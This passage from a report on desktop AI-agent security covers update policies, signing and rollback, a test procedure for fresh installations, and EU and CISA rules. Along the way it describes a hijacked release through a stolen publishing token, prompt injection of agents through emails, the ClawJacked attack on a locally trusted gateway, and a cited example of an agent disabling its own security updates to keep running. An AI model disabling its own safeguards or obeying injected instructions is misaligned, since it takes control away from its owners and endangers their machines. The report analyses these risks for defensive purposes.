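Rizwan is too generous in arguing that OpenClaw is a legitimate project whose installation posed no security risk. A fresh copy with no accounts connected can do little until somebody sets it up, but the developers had still received a powerful program they never chose, and their employers had gained an unmanaged agent. More importantly, whoever held the token could have published anything, including a password-stealing program that would have reached the same machines in the same eight hours.

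### Automatic or manual updates

Waiting to install updates is generally risky, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. However, a Cline user who waited a day before updating would have avoided the bad release.

A rough calculation can show how the two dangers compare. Suppose 10,000 people run an agent. With manual updates, they install new versions at the rate found in the OpenClaw scan, about 2.5 percent a day. With automatic updates, each agent checks once a day at a random time. A staged release offers the new version to 5 percent of agents on the first day and to the rest on the second. An agent-day is one agent running flawed code for one day.

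| Update policy | Vulnerable agent-days in the month after a fix | Agents that install a bad release withdrawn after eight hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 211,000 | 80 |
| Automatic, everyone at once | 5,000 | 3,300 |
| Automatic, staged | 14,500 | 170 |

The columns can't simply be added, because a bad release runs an attacker's code on every machine that installs it, while most vulnerable agents may never be attacked. Compared with manual updating, the staged policy avoids about 197,000 vulnerable days but adds about 90 bad installations. Even with one bad release for every genuine fix, which would be an extraordinarily high rate, manual updating would be better only if each bad installation did more harm than 2,000 vulnerable days.

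Security updates should install automatically by default, in stages, with a simple way to postpone them or turn them off. An update may arrive while an agent is halfway through a job, so the updater should wait for a pause. It should not wait indefinitely, because some agents work all day.

The agent should not be able to change its update settings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies in four other countries, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts. A desktop agent told to finish a long job overnight could do the same.

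### Signing, staged release and rollback

To sign an update, the vendor calculates a hash of the file and encodes it with a private key. The updater on the user's machine checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if the check fails. This protects users if an attacker tampers with the download server, but not if the attacker has the private key or the registry accepts any package uploaded with a valid token, as npm did in Cline's case.

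Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Each version now carries an attestation, a signed record of the source code and build job that produced it. An installer that required one would have rejected a version uploaded with only a stolen token.

But an attestation can't show that the build job was clean. An attacker who had planted files in Cline's cache might have made the release job itself produce a malicious version with a genuine attestation. Cline also closed that route by no longer letting jobs that handle publishing credentials use the cache.

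A staged release gives the vendor time to notice crashes, complaints or an unexplained extra program before most users have the new version. The limit on how many users get each stage has to be set where publishing access can't change it, in the updater or on a separately protected server. Otherwise a thief with the publishing token could offer a bad version to everyone at once. When criminals are already exploiting a flaw that the update fixes, the vendor should shorten the stages from days to hours.

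Rollback returns users to the previous version when a release goes wrong. The older version may contain flaws that the newer one fixed, and an attacker could try to push machines back to it, since its signature is still valid. The updater should refuse any version below a minimum safe version unless the owner deliberately overrides this limit.

A change in how the agent stores data can also make rollback difficult. Help Net Security reports that OpenClaw 2.0 moves sessions and transcripts into a database. To return to an older release that uses files, an owner must first restore the archived transcripts with the new version's command-line tool, and sessions created after the move don't appear in the old version. A cautious owner may well postpone 2.0 for this reason and so go without its security improvements. Shipping those improvements separately would have let owners install them without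 changing how their data is stored.

An agent's behaviour can change without any update on the user's machine, because the model usually runs on a provider's server. The joint guidance recommends being able to return to "known-good agent behaviours". For a desktop agent, this means also recording the model version, and restoring it if the provider still offers it.

### Testing a fresh installation

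A vendor, reviewer or company can check an agent's defaults in an afternoon. The tester needs a clean virtual machine, a second computer on the same network, fake passwords and tokens, and a small web server. The tester accepts the recommended choice at each setup screen and changes no settings afterwards.

| Step | What the tester does | Pass condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open ports | Lists the listening ports before and after installation, then tries the new ones from the second computer | The agent listens only on loopback, and the second computer can't connect |
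| Connection without a secret | Sends an order with no token and then with a wrong one, from a local program and from a web page | The agent carries out no order |
| Stored secrets | Searches the disk for the made-up tokens, from another user account and through a command the agent runs | Neither search finds a readable copy |
| File outside the workspace | Asks the agent to read a marker file in another folder and create an empty file beside it | The system blocks both actions, or the agent asks first and does nothing without an answer |
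| Network request | Asks the agent to send the word "test" to the tester's server with a shell command | The server receives nothing unless the tester approves the address |
| Unsigned skill | Installs a harmless skill that has no signature, then asks the agent to install it | The agent refuses, or requires confirmation on a screen it can't operate |
| Upgrade | Installs an older version with the settings usual at the time, upgrades it and repeats the steps above | Each result is as safe as on a fresh installation, or the upgrade lists every weaker setting and asks |

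The requests should be open and ordinary. If the model declines to read the marker file, the settings remain untested, so the tester should repeat the action directly through the agent's tool.

The tester should also record whether the system blocked an action or asked the user to approve it. Both count as a pass, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command when asked. A container image needs its own test run because its network settings often differ. A vendor can automate the whole procedure and hold back any release that fails a step the previous release passed.

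### OpenClaw 2.0 on paper

The documentation and published reviews of OpenClaw 2.0 are detailed enough to predict most of the results for a regular installation.

| Step | Expected result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open ports | Pass | The gateway listens only on loopback |
| Connection without a secret | Pass | Authentication is on, and setup generates a random token |
| Stored secrets | Fail | Stored passwords and API keys are unencrypted on disk, and the agent's commands have the owner's access |
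| File outside the workspace | Fail | The sandbox and approval prompts are both off |
| Network request | Fail | Commands can reach the internet without approval |
| Unsigned skill | Probably fail | Researchers found no signature check in the spring, and signing on ClawHub was still a proposal in May |
| Upgrade | Unclear | Broad old approvals lapse, but other saved settings need a real test |

OpenClaw already includes a sandbox, a container with a separate workspace and no network connection. Turning it on would probably change two of the clear failures, the file and network results, to passes.

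These are predictions, and a real test could overturn some of them. For example, OpenClaw's pages give conflicting network defaults for Docker. A scripted test can also pass falsely. According to Help Net Security, a setup that skips starting the service can finish successfully with no gateway running. The first two steps would then pass only because there was nothing to connect to, so the script has to check the health report first. Scripted installation keeps one safeguard, because the person installing still has to acknowledge the risks even when requesting machine-readable output.

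### Which rules are binding

No rule discussed here prescribes a test like this one, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will legally require secure defaults in many commercial agents. The guidance from CISA and its partners is only advice.

| Rule | Binding? | What it covers | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duties in the Act | Yes | Connected products supplied commercially in the EU, including those already on the market | Since September 11, 2026 |
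| Main duties in the Act, including secure defaults | Yes | Connected products placed on the EU market from that date, and older ones after a substantial modification | From December 11, 2027 |
| Duties of open-source stewards | Yes, but without fines | Organisations that support open-source products meant for commercial use | Apparently from December 11, 2027 |
| Joint guidance on agents | No | Organisations that design, supply or run agents based on language models | Published in spring 2026 |

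The Act covers software as well as devices, including software that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business. It also covers the vendor's remote processing if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If Meta offers Muse in the EU, the Mac app and the cloud machine it uses would probably count as one product.

### Secure defaults and updates under the Act

From December 2027 a manufacturer must supply its product with a "secure by default configuration" and a way to reset it to its original state. The only exception is for a product tailor-made for a business customer who has agreed to something else. The Act doesn't define "secure by default". Manufacturers must apply the requirement on the basis of a risk assessment that considers the product's intended and reasonably foreseeable uses.

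That wording would make it hard for a commercial vendor to rely on OpenClaw's assumption of a single trusted owner, because anyone selling an agent that connects to email can foresee that it will read strangers' messages. The vendor could still argue that having a second model review each action is enough protection. Technical standards may settle such arguments, since under the Act, a product that meets the standards listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

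Under the Act, security updates must install automatically by default where applicable, and users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Manufacturers must distribute security updates securely and free of charge, and separate them from new features where technically feasible. If the Act's main duties had applied to OpenClaw 2.0, the project would have had to explain why its security changes came with a data migration.

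Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They may fix only the newest version if users of older ones can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for changes to their hardware or other software. OpenClaw is less than a year old, so there is little evidence about how long people will keep a desktop agent, and vendors have an incentive to estimate a short life.

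Breaching these requirements or the reporting duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What vendors must report now

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning to the responsible national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. Manufacturers must also inform the affected users.

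"Actively exploited" means that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. Patrick Wardle's demonstration of the Muse flaw on his own devices, published ten days after the duty began, would not meet that test. An event like the Cline release would probably count as a severe incident, because a stranger had gained the ability to put malicious code on users' machines. The definition of a severe incident includes events that could lead to malicious code, so an event can qualify even if the payload was harmless.

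Prompt injection is a harder case. The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions fits "susceptibility" fairly well. If regulators read the definition this broadly, a commercial vendor that learns criminals are hijacking its agent through emails would have to report it, even though no line of code is faulty. Those reports could supply some of the missing evidence on how often attacks succeed, though under the Act the public would get only a general report on trends every two years.

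### Open-source projects and the companies that sell them

An open-source steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation appears to qualify, since it is a non-profit and companies build products on its software. Donations or code from those companies don't by themselves make the project commercial. If the foundation began making money from OpenClaw for purposes other than its non-profit aims, it could count as a manufacturer and take on the full set of duties.

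A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. These duties come from Article 24, which is not among the provisions that took effect early, so the table gives a cautious date.

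The Act doesn't require a steward to ship secure defaults, so the foundation could keep OpenClaw's sandbox off in 2028. But a company that sold a small computer under its own brand with OpenClaw installed would be its manufacturer, and would have to choose defaults that meet the requirements. It would also have to check the open-source components it uses, report any vulnerability it finds in them to their maintainers, and share a fix if it writes one. These duties don't directly protect people who download OpenClaw themselves, though they may benefit from fixes that companies send back.

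### Guidance from CISA, its partners and NIST

The joint guidance on agents comes from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced it as an information sheet on April 30, and CISA (2026) followed a day later. The guidance addresses government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, so home users are not its main audience.

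Its general advice is that organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out connecting an agent to an ordinary work mailbox, which nearly always contains something sensitive. Many companies will ignore advice that excludes the most popular use of the product, and the more specific recommendations would probably help them more.

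The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use "secure by default" mainly to mean that an agent should fail safely, by stopping when a situation is uncertain and referring the matter to a person. OpenClaw fails safely when an approval prompt goes unanswered, but Claude Code does not when a component of its sandbox is missing. The guidance also recommends increasing an agent's access in stages, restricting it to approved versions of tools, and preventing it from changing its own privileges or writing to its logs.

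The guidance refers organisations to work by NIST, the US standards institute, for broader security principles. This work includes Zero Trust Architecture, which was not written for desktop agents and does not bind private vendors. The document's central idea is that a system should not trust a connection merely because of where it comes from. OpenClaw's gateway trusted connections because they were local, which made the ClawJacked attack possible.
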